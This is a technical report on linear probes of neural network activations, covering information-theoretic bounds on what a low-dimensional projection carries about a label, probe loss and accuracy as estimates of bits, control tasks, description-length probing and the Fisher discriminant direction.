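# Linear Probing of Neural Networks: How Much Label Information a Low-Dimensional Linear Projection Can Carry

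## Linear probes and the information a projection can hold

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers use to find out what information a neural network's internal activity contains. They run the network on many inputs, record the numbers that one layer produces, and train the probe to predict some property of each input from those numbers alone. A probe on a language model might predict whether a word is a noun, or whether a sentence is true. If the probe's predictions are accurate on new inputs, the recorded numbers contain information about the property.

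A linear probe can often predict a property from very few directions in activation space, sometimes only one. A layer may have thousands of activations, and projecting them onto one direction leaves a single number. Information theory defines exactly how much information that number holds about the property and how much a second or third number would add, and it sets an upper limit on both amounts.

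### From a layer to a projection

Each layer of a neural network transforms its input into a list of numbers, called activations. The D activations at one layer for one input make up the representation x, a point in D-dimensional space. In a language model, each layer has one such vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word), so the experimenter has to reduce these to one vector per input, usually by taking the last token's vector or averaging over all tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common target for probing, the residual stream, a running total to which each block of the network adds its output.

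The label, written y, is the property that the probe has to predict, and it takes one of C values or classes. The probe computes

probabilities = softmax(Wx + b),

where W has one row of weights per class, b is a list of offsets, and softmax is the function that turns C scores into C probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct class). The network itself stays frozen. Because the loss is convex in W and b, there are no poor local minima for the fit to get stuck in.

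The method got its name from Alain and Bengio (2016), who in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network to take readings without changing it. Others had been fitting similar classifiers to the representations of language systems since about 2015, according to the history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Freezing the network also makes probes faster to train, because its activations can be saved and reused. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, an image classifier, but could train on 6,000 a second once they had saved the activations to disk.

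A direction is a vector v in the representation space, and projecting x onto it gives the single number v·x. Stacking k directions as the rows of a matrix A gives the projection Ax, a list of k numbers, with k much smaller than D. For practical reasons, Alain and Bengio kept a random 1,000 of the 426,320 activations at one probing point in the image network Inception v3, which amounts to projecting onto 1,000 coordinate axes. This section is about much smaller values of k and well-chosen directions.

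The readout turns the k numbers into a prediction, and it may be linear or nonlinear. An ordinary linear probe combines the projection and the readout. Its C scores are projections onto the C rows of W, and since softmax depends only on the differences between scores, at most C − 1 directions affect the prediction. For a yes/no label, the only such direction is the difference between the two rows.

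### Uncertainty in bits

The measure of uncertainty goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The entropy of a label is

H(y) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

summed over the classes c, where p(c) is the share of inputs in class c. A yes/no label that splits the inputs evenly has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% of the answers are "yes" the entropy is only 0.47 bits, since a blind guess is usually right.

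Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty from seeing something else:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y|x),

where H(y|x) is the entropy that remains, on average, once x is known. Suppose a detector agrees with a balanced yes/no label nine times in ten, whichever way the label falls. After a look at the detector the odds are 90 to 10, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, and the detector therefore carries 0.53 bits about the label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that estimating this quantity, with a representation for x and a linguistic property for y, is what probing ought to mean.

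Conditional mutual information is the information that a new variable b adds about the label once an earlier one, a, is known:

I(b; y | a) = H(y|a) − H(y|a, b).

An exact copy of the detector adds no information about the label, but a variable that is uninformative on its own can add a lot. Suppose a and b are independent fair coin flips and the label y is whether they differ. Then b alone gives no information about y, but once a is known, b gives a full bit. By the chain rule, the information from a and the information b adds given a sum to the total: I(a, b; y) = I(a; y) + I(b; y | a). Choosing directions one at a time uses this rule, with a as the directions already chosen and b as the candidate. A candidate's information on its own can therefore be a poor guide to how much it adds.

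### The ceiling

One line of inequalities governs everything that follows:

I(Ax; y) ≤ I(x; y) ≤ H(y) ≤ log₂ C.

The rightmost step holds because a label with C classes has at most log₂ C bits of entropy, and reaches that maximum only when the classes are equally common. Pimentel and colleagues used 16 part-of-speech tags for English, so the maximum was 4 bits, and the entropy in their data was 3.61 bits. The middle step holds because nothing can remove more uncertainty about the label than there was. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, write this limit with the larger of the two variables' entropies, which is correct but looser than necessary, since the label's own entropy is already a limit.

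The step on the left is the data processing inequality: no function of x, computed without further access to y, can contain more information about y than x does. A projection is such a function. The proof takes two applications of the chain rule to the pair (x, Ax), one in each order:

I(x; y) + I(Ax; y | x) = I(Ax; y) + I(x; y | Ax).

Anyone who knows x can work out Ax, so the second term on the left is zero. What remains is

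I(x; y) − I(Ax; y) = I(x; y | Ax),

and conditional mutual information is never negative. The identity gives more than the inequality, because it puts a size on the loss. A projection loses exactly what the full representation could still add for someone who already had the projected numbers, and it loses nothing when that remainder is zero. Pimentel and colleagues use the same identity to compare the language model BERT with a cruder description of each word that ignores its context. For English part-of-speech tags they estimated 3.38 bits from BERT and 3.22 from the context-free word vectors, so context added about 0.16 bits.

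A projection can carry at most one bit of information about a balanced yes/no label, whatever the size of the network and however many directions the projection uses. If the best single direction already carries 0.9 bits, all further directions together can add at most 0.1 bits. The limit is lower for unbalanced labels. A property that occurs in one input in a hundred has only 0.08 bits of entropy, so even a perfect probe could recover no more than that.

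Neither D nor k appears on the right-hand side, so the ceiling also gives no minimum number of directions. If sixteen classes formed sixteen well-separated clumps along a line, one direction would carry all of the label's information. The number of directions a label needs depends on how the classes are arranged in the representation space.

### Information held, kept and usable

"How much information a probe finds" can refer to any of three quantities. The first is I(x; y), the information the representation x contains about the label y. The second is I(Ax; y), the information that remains after A projects x to k dimensions. The third is the part of I(Ax; y) that a linear readout can use, which may be much smaller.

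The amount of information held is the least useful of these for a large network. Pimentel and colleagues observe that a language model almost never gives two different inputs exactly the same vector. If so, a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its vectors, and we know without running a probe that BERT's representation holds exactly as much information about any linguistic label as the original text. They conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

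The same reasoning applies to a projection. In any countable set of distinct representations, two have the same value of v·x only if v is exactly perpendicular to the difference between them, and a randomly chosen v avoids this for every pair with probability one. With infinitely precise arithmetic, almost any single direction therefore keeps all the information in the representation, though scrambled across the far decimal places. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make a similar point with a code that gives every sentence its own integer. The integer is useless, yet it has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation does.

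Information kept is a sensible quantity only if each class is treated as a smooth cloud of points, so that nearby values of v·x are ambiguous between classes. The usual choice is the shared-covariance Gaussian model, in which each class is a Gaussian with its own mean and the same covariance. Under this kind of assumption, some directions keep much more information than others, so it makes sense to look for the best. The sections on the single most informative direction, the best set of several directions, and greedy selection of orthogonal directions all concern information kept, as do the examination of the proof and the section on what the number of directions measures.

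The other approach is to limit the readout. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information relative to a family V of permitted prediction rules. Let H_V(y|x) be the lowest average log loss that a rule in V can achieve using x, and H_V(y) the lowest without x. Usable information is the difference, H_V(y) − H_V(y|x). This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it is what a linear probe estimates if V contains only linear rules followed by softmax. The paper's motivating example is an encrypted message, which contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text but gives no usable information to a reader who cannot break the code.

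A small example separates kept from usable. Let a direction give v·x = 0 for every "no" input, and let the "yes" inputs fall half at −2 and half at +2, with the two labels equally common. The projection keeps the full bit, since the distance from zero gives the label away. A linear readout has to raise or lower its probability steadily as v·x grows, and by symmetry the best it can do is to ignore the number and answer 50% every time. It extracts zero bits. (A hard cut at +1 would still be right three times in four, so accuracy and bits can disagree.)

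Usable information can also increase from one layer to the next, although the information held cannot. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained digit-recognition network and found that the error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. The random weights spread the images out in a way that suited a linear classifier, and most of the gain came at the first nonlinearity. In the trained ResNet-50, with 1,000 classes of photograph, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. In a 24-layer speech model, Choi and colleagues found that the linear probe's estimate of word information rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell, while the estimate from retraining all the later layers as one large probe was higher throughout.

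Xu and colleagues describe such rises in usable information as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) marks the difference by calling usable information "observer-relative".

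The substantive disagreement is about what probes are for. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most powerful probe available, since it comes closest to the true mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information was never the goal, and that choosing a linear family is a hypothesis about how the network lays out a property. They seem to be right, because if the amount of information is known in advance, only the layout is left to discover. Whether a property is laid out linearly can also depend on exactly how the label is defined. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's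 colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and whose turn it is, and, as in the coin-flip example, no linear readout can combine the two.

A linear projection never increases the information a linear readout can use, because any weighted sum of the k numbers in Ax is also a weighted sum of the D activations in x. For a yes/no label, the best linear probe on the whole representation uses a single direction. Once the projection includes that direction, adding more directions cannot improve a linear readout on the same data distribution. Extra directions can help a nonlinear readout, and they may help when the data change, which the section on distribution shift covers.

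Usable information can also be measured conditionally. Hewitt and colleagues trained one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the representation, then took the difference in performance. They used this to test how much the top layer of ELMo, an older language model, adds about part of speech beyond the fixed vector for each word. Subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's own score gave 0.16 bits. Conditioning on the baseline gave 0.20 bits, because information that the word vector supplies but the layer lacks no longer lowered the result.

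Experiments directly measure only usable information. A probe's loss on fresh data gives a lower bound on the information the projection keeps, so a low score is ambiguous. As Barez and colleagues note, the property may be absent or the probe may be too weak to decode it. A high score shows that the property is decodable, but not whether the network uses it. The next section works out how tight the lower bound is and what accuracy adds to it.

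## From a probe's loss and accuracy to bits of information

A single subtraction converts a probe's average loss on fresh data into a guaranteed minimum number of bits. Accuracy converts only into a wide range of bits. Both conversions fail if the experimenter scores the probe on its training examples, and they fail badly when the layer has more activations than the experiment has examples.

### The cross-entropy bound

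Let z = Ax stand for the projected numbers. Let p(y|z) be the true probability of each class given z, and q(y|z) the probability that the probe outputs. The probe's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q(y|z) over new inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits the loss into two parts:

E[−log₂ q(y|z)] = E[−log₂ p(y|z)] + E[log₂ (p(y|z) / q(y|z))].

The first part is H(y|Ax), the uncertainty that really remains after the projection. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, and it equals zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Subtracting both sides from H(y) gives

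H(y) − loss = I(Ax; y) − divergence ≤ I(Ax; y).

Pimentel and colleagues derive this bound for a whole representation, and the same derivation holds for a projection. Most software reports the loss in nats, which must be divided by 0.693 to get bits. If the label is balanced and the loss is 0.35 nats, or 0.505 bits, the projection carries at least 0.495 bits about the label. The test set adds sampling error. For a probe that is always 91% confident and wrong on 9% of inputs, the standard error on 1,000 test inputs is about 0.03 bits.

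The divergence grows with every flaw in the probe's probabilities, including overconfidence. For example, a probe might pick the right answer nine times in ten on a balanced label but always give its answer a probability of 99.9%. Each mistake adds almost 10 bits to the total loss, so the average loss is 0.998 bits and the bound guarantees only 0.002 bits. Lowering the confidence to 90% raises the guaranteed amount to 0.53 bits without changing any of the probe's answers. It is therefore worth refitting a probe's confidence on separate examples before reporting a result in bits.

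Comparisons need more care, because the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference between the true values. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 nonlinear probes for each estimate and kept the best. Still, in six of their eleven languages the part-of-speech estimate for BERT was no higher than the one for context-free word vectors, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. If BERT's vector determines which word it stands for, as they assume, it must carry at least as much part-of-speech information as the context-free vector. The probe on BERT must therefore have had the larger divergence in those languages.

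*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) rearranges the same identity to argue that a loss can be low either because the representation is rich in information or because the divergence is small, meaning that the probe has learned the task well. Either can explain why one loss is lower than another. But a single loss below H(y) shows that the projection carries some information, because without any, the loss would be at least H(y) however good the probe was.

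### Why the estimate can rise with depth

A linear probe's estimate of label information can rise from one layer to the next, even though the information itself cannot. Choi and colleagues attribute the rise to the divergence, the information the probe misses, which shrinks as the classes become easier to separate with a plane. Suppose one layer holds 0.9 bits and a linear probe misses 0.5 of them, while the next layer holds 0.8 bits and the probe misses 0.1. The estimate then rises from 0.4 to 0.7 bits, even though the information falls by 0.1 bits.

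In their speech model, the estimate for words peaked in the middle layers, which fits this account. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units gave estimates between those of the linear probe and those from retraining all the later layers. The peak also depended on the label. It disappeared when the probe identified 99 phonemes instead of 76 words, and flattened as the experimenters dropped the rarer words.

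However, the data processing inequality covers a layer's complete output, and Choi and colleagues averaged each layer's vectors over time before probing. One layer's average is not a function of the previous layer's average, so some of the rise could be a real increase in the information in the averaged vector. The same applies to any probe on a single token's vector in a language model, since later layers bring in information from other tokens.

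Choi and colleagues also propose the margin, the width of the empty strip between two separable classes, as a measure of how good a representation is. They prove that a linear probe's estimate for a balanced yes/no label is off by less than e^(−d) when the margin is d. But they measure the margin in units of the probe's score, so multiplying the weights by ten also multiplies the margin by ten. For any separable classes, large enough weights therefore bring the probe's estimate as close to the full bit as desired. The margin matters only when something, such as a penalty on the weights' size, limits them.

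### From accuracy to bits

Suppose that the label is balanced and that the best possible readout of a projection is right 90% of the time. At each value of z, let e(z) be the probability of the less likely class, which is the chance that the best guess is wrong there. The uncertainty remaining at z is h(e(z)), where h is the entropy of a yes/no variable:

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

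Between e = 0 and e = ½, this curve rises from 0 to 1 and bulges upward, so it lies above the straight line 2e. The average of e(z) is 0.1, so the average of h(e(z)) is at most h(0.1) = 0.47 because of the bulge, and at least 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 because the curve lies above the line. The projection therefore carries between 0.53 and 0.80 bits.

Both ends are attainable. The low end occurs when every prediction has the same 10% chance of error. The high end occurs when z determines the label for 80% of inputs and leaves both labels equally likely for the other 20%.

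It follows that the direction with the lower error can carry less information. Let u·x be +1 or −1, with a sign that disagrees with the label on a random 9% of inputs. Let v·x be 0 on a random 20% of inputs and otherwise have the sign of the label. The best readout of u·x errs 9% of the time and the best readout of v·x errs 10% of the time, yet u·x carries 0.56 bits and v·x carries 0.80. Anyone choosing directions by accuracy would pick u. A logistic probe's loss would correctly favour v, because a sigmoid curve can match the true probabilities in both cases. (A proof examined later in the report treats minimum error and maximum information as the same criterion.)

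Choi and colleagues give a looser range for a probe's estimated bits based on its accuracy. The range holds for any number of classes and for any probe, whether or not it is the best available. For a balanced yes/no label at 90% accuracy, the upper end is 0.9 bits. The lower end depends on the smallest probability the probe ever gives to the correct class, and it falls below zero if that probability is small. In their experiments, accuracy and estimated bits mostly moved together, but in the early layers the retrained networks had slightly lower accuracy than the linear probes and higher estimated bits.

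Accuracy is an even worse guide to information when the labels are unbalanced. If a property occurs in one input in a hundred, a probe that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate but extracts zero bits about the label.

### What a linear readout misses

So far the readout could take any form. Suppose the projection is a single number z with a standard normal distribution, and the label is "yes" whenever z is more than 0.674 away from zero. Half of all draws are that far out, so the label is balanced, and since z determines it completely, the projection carries one bit of information about the label.

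Logistic regression extracts none of this information, for the same reason as in the earlier example with "yes" inputs on both sides of zero. Flipping the sign of the weight on z leaves the average loss unchanged, and the loss is convex, so the best weight is zero and the probe outputs 50% for every input.

A hard cut that predicts "yes" above 0.674 and "no" below it does better. It is right 75% of the time, since the only errors come from the lower tail. Its "yes" predictions are always right and its "no" predictions are right two times in three, so the prediction carries 0.31 bits about the label. Logistic regression on z alone cannot reproduce this rule, because its probability of "yes" would have to level off at one third on one side and at one on the other, while a logistic curve levels off at zero and one. Adding z² as a second input lets the regression recover the whole bit.

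A small text classifier, built as an exercise for people learning interpretability, has this geometry. It detects eight simple properties of a text, such as whether it mentions food or a country. Linear probes on 64 of its activations predict seven of the properties almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995. (AUC is the chance that a random "yes" input scores higher than a random "no" input, so guessing gives 0.5.) For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.49, while a small nonlinear probe had 0.99.

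The network encoded mentions of food and mentions of a country along the same direction. The sign of the projection onto this direction shows whether the text mentions food, and a projection close to zero means that it mentions a country. The square of the projection predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.98. The two properties were statistically independent in the data, so a correlation between them does not explain this result. A second network, trained with a penalty whenever a linear probe could read "country", still classified countries with 95% accuracy. The AUC for "country" in this network was 0.52 with a linear probe and 0.97 with a nonlinear one.

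The usable information defined by Xu and colleagues, often called V-information after the family V of permitted readouts, sits between what a trained probe reports and what the projection keeps:

H(y) − loss ≤ I_V(Ax → y) ≤ I(Ax; y).

Here I_V(Ax → y) is the score of the best readout in V, and the first inequality holds on average over test sets. In the example above, if V is the set of linear readouts, the three quantities are about zero, zero and one bit. More data will close the left gap, which comes from imperfect fitting, but will not reduce the right gap, which comes from restricting the readout to be linear. Some familiar statistics are special cases of V-information. For example, if V consists of linear predictions of a numerical label with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information is the share of variance explained, R², multiplied by the label's variance.

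Pimentel and colleagues advise using the most powerful probe available in order to close the gap on the right. With limited data, this can widen the gap on the left by more than it narrows the one on the right. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, a probe with two hidden layers did worse than logistic regression when the input was a sparse vector of word counts. It is safer to train both kinds of probe, choose between them on separate validation data, and report the held-out loss of the one chosen.

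### More activations than examples

The bound requires a test set not used to fit the probe. On the training set, a linear probe with enough activations can reach near-zero loss even on random labels.

If the N representation vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many activations as examples, then the N equations w·x = ±1 have a solution w for every choice of signs. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a result of this kind for its own model of noisy labels. Scaling up such a w drives the training loss towards zero, so an experimenter who subtracted this loss from H(y) would conclude that the representation carries the label's full entropy, even if the label is meaningless.

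Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how far the problem extends. N points can have 2^N different yes/no labelings. If the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments, the number of labelings that a hyperplane in D dimensions can separate is

2 Σ C(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to D,

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. As a fraction of all labelings, this equals the chance of getting at most D heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The fraction is 1 up to N = D + 1, exactly one half at N = 2(D + 1), and close to zero soon after. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) likens the drop to a phase transition. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe can fit practically every labeling of 7,500 examples and practically no labeling of 9,000.

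Many probing experiments are on the wrong side of that line. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that, with only a few training examples per dataset, a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of six datasets and 28 layers. The labels were real, so part of this success must be signal, but 100% training accuracy cannot show how much.

A one-dimensional projection can still overfit if the experimenter searched D dimensions to find its direction. Suppose the activations are independent standard normal noise, unrelated to the label, and the chosen direction is the difference between the two class averages in the training set. With N/2 examples in each class, every coordinate of that difference has variance 4/N, so its length is about 2√(D/N). The training averages are therefore about 2√(D/N) standard deviations apart along this direction, and a cut halfway between them classifies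 a training example correctly with probability of about Φ(√(D/N)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 84% when there are as many examples as activations, and still 62% with ten examples per activation. On fresh data, the same cut is right half the time. The discriminant direction, covered in the next section, also requires an estimate of the covariance, which is another source of overfitting.

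The same problem can affect the test set. If thirty independent probes that perform at chance are tested on the same 200 examples, the best of them will score about 57% on average. Choosing a layer, token position or direction by its test score therefore inflates that score, so the choice should be made on separate examples.

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for V-information estimated from the training data themselves. With high probability, the estimate differs from the true value by at most

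4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

where R measures how well the family V can fit random noise on N examples, B limits the size of any single log probability, and 2δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For linear predictions of a numerical label, with a limit on the size of the weights and of the vectors, the bound shrinks as 1/√N and D does not appear in it. A penalty on the weights can thus do the work of having fewer activations. The guarantee is loose, however. For vectors and labels of length at most 1 and 10,000 examples, it allows an error of about 0.38 nats at 98% confidence.

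Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure linear separability without training a classifier. They gave language models 256 nested true/false expressions to evaluate step by step, and asked how many dimensions a random projection needs to keep the "true" and "false" cases linearly separable. Their measure, manifold capacity, is 2 divided by that number. Capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote down an intermediate result and soon fell almost to the level of random labels. Probe accuracy for the same result stayed above 90% while the model worked out the next two results. The measures can differ because one well-chosen direction may still separate the classes when most random projections no longer do. The probe is therefore the relevant measure of the information in the best small projection, provided that its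 test data are clean.

### Control tasks

We cannot tell from clean test data alone what the probe had to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore compared the real task with a control task. Their main real task was to predict part of speech, with 45 possible tags, on a standard corpus of English text. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. A probe can predict the control label on new sentences only if it can identify the word and has memorised that word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

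The results on ELMo's first layer, in per cent, were as follows.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, through 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The second row is the most relevant to low-dimensional projections. Restricting the probe to ten directions lowered its accuracy on the 45 tags by 0.2 points and its control accuracy by 7. The real tags lie in a small subspace, unlike the random control tags. Cutting the training data also helped the part-of-speech probes. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, switches off random units during training, but it did not help reliably.

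Ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe can rely on memorised words there. On the harder task of predicting which other word in the sentence a word depends on, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, against 93.0% on the control task.

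Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe reveals linguistic structure in the representation or has merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction. They are right in terms of information, because a probe that predicts labels for new sentences from x uses information in x, whether the labels are the real ones or the control labels, which depend on the word. But a probe can reach 97% accuracy either when the representation groups words by part of speech or when it only identifies each word and the probe learns which part of speech goes with it. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to distinguish these two cases, which cannot be done by measuring mutual information.

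Pimentel and colleagues' criticisms of the control task are stronger. The ideal solver for that task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly, although knowing a word's usual part of speech is largely a matter of memory. They propose changing the representation instead of the label, and measuring how much information BERT adds to a context-free vector for the word.

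Zhu and Rudzicz tried to reconcile the two camps by showing that both methods have errors of the same form when cross-entropy replaces accuracy. Their derivation assumes that the control label is independent of the representation. This is true if the experimenter shuffles labels across individual tokens, but not in Hewitt and Liang's design, where the label is a fixed function of the word. The control accuracy of 92.8% shows that the representation carries information about that label.

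The experiments also provide weaker support than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it matches the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion. But that correlation is also low. Selectivity measured by accuracy had a correlation with selectivity measured by cross-entropy of only 0.13 in English and 0.06 in French and Spanish, so the unit of measurement had a large effect on which probe looked best.

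In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that reads a label by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on random tags for words, only about 20 points below its score on the real tags. Judged by selectivity, the gap between those two scores, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Accuracy on random labels may not come from the probe alone, because the representation may make some arbitrary assignments easy to learn.

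Barez and colleagues describe control tasks more simply, as random labels that break any real link between activations and the property. Current studies adapt the idea to the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to follow the state of a computation through a sequence, then shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, ten times and with three trained models. For parity (whether a count is odd or even), average control accuracies were between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the unshuffled labels reached at least 99.97%.

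*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gave all states at the same position one random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that position could not explain a difference in score between a probe and this control. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one language model and 0.26 in another.

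### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) replace the comparison of accuracies with one number that includes the effort of learning, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, since a label to which the probe gives probability q takes only −log₂ q bits. But Bob does not have the probe, so the message length must also account for it.

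One method, the online code, makes her pay indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no compression. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, with portions that roughly double each time. If q_i is the probe trained on the first i portions and C the number of classes, the total is

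L = t₁ log₂ C − Σ log₂ q_i(labels in portion i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion. A probe that needs many examples to become accurate pays for its early mistakes. The other method, the variational code, charges for the weights directly. It treats each weight as uncertain and adds the divergence between the fitted distribution of weights and one agreed in advance, so that a weight needing little precision costs little.

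Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with about 950,000 training words and a probe with two hidden layers. In the table, "control" means random tags for words, and code lengths are for online codes, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code, real | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
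| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, and the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by code length did not. The variational method pruned the probe as it trained. At layer 0 it left 33 and 49 units at the inputs of the probe's last two layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

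Code length still gives a lower bound on mutual information, H(y) − L/N, because L/N is on average at least H(y|x). This bound is looser than the one from the final probe's loss. On layer 1, the real tags take about 0.1 bits per word to encode, compared with 5.5 bits uncompressed.

When the number of examples N is large, a probe with m free parameters adds roughly (m/2) log₂ N bits to the code. For a million examples, a yes/no probe on 4,096 activations adds about 41,000 bits, while a probe on one direction fixed in advance adds about 20. If the experimenter used the labels to find that direction, Bob does not know it, so the code must also include the bits needed to describe it. Description length therefore accounts for the search for a direction, unlike accuracy.

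The measured codelength can depend on how it is computed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses online codes and cites earlier work in which variational codes were often much too long. It averages over ten random orderings of the data because the online total depends on which examples come first. Voita and Titov found that variational and online codes mostly agreed, with an exception when they compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 thousand bits), but the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65 thousand bits).

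### What the input already gives away

Random networks are a useful baseline because a probe's held-out score can be high even if the network has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden coordinates through 256 random cosine waves and then through a network with random weights, and trained a linear probe to recover the coordinates. Once the network was about 100 units wide, R² was close to 1 and a trained network did no better. A weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

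Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore reads each probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score available from some simple part of the input, chosen to suit the question, and the ceiling is the best score available from the whole input. The adjusted score is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

the share of the available room that the representation fills. Garg uses R², but the same formula works in bits, with the information from the simple part as the floor and the information from the full input as the ceiling.

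In one test, small transformers combined the results of several studies, each with a reported effect and a known sampling error, and had to infer how much the true effects varied between studies. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision. When the data changed so that sampling error dominated, the probe's R² dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The adjusted score rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² did not mean that the representation had got worse. Conditional probing, which measures what the representation adds to a baseline, would have been misleading here because that gain fell by about half.

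Garg could compute the ceiling exactly because he had designed the data. For a real language model, the ceiling has to be estimated with another probe, and an estimate that is too low makes the adjusted score too high. The floor is easier to obtain. Garg computed it for four well-known probing results on language models by measuring what the input text alone could predict. These results concerned the location of places, positions in Othello, whether a statement is true, and what kind of person the user is. Some of the findings held up against this baseline, but in others the text accounted for most of the probe's success.

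## The single most informative direction

If two classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, one direction carries all the information the representation holds about an input's class. This direction is the inverse of the shared covariance matrix multiplied by the difference between the class means. For given class frequencies, the number of bits it carries depends only on how many standard deviations separate the means along it. It usually differs from the line joining the two means, but many researchers use that line because it is easier to estimate and often works better for changing a network's behaviour.

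### The discriminant direction

In the shared-covariance Gaussian model, let μ₀ and μ₁ be the means of the "no" and "yes" classes and Σ their common covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The density of class c at x is proportional to

exp(−½ (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)).

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "yes" equal the log of the ratio of the two densities plus the log of the ratio of the class frequencies. Both densities contain the term −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels. What remains is linear in x:

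log [p(yes|x) / p(no|x)] = w·x + constant, where w = Σ⁻¹δ and δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The vector w is the discriminant direction. The class frequencies affect only the constant, so an unbalanced label changes the cut-off but not the direction. The method is often called Fisher's linear discriminant after Ronald Fisher, who derived the same formula in 1936 without assuming Gaussian classes. He looked for the weighted sum of measurements with the largest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them.

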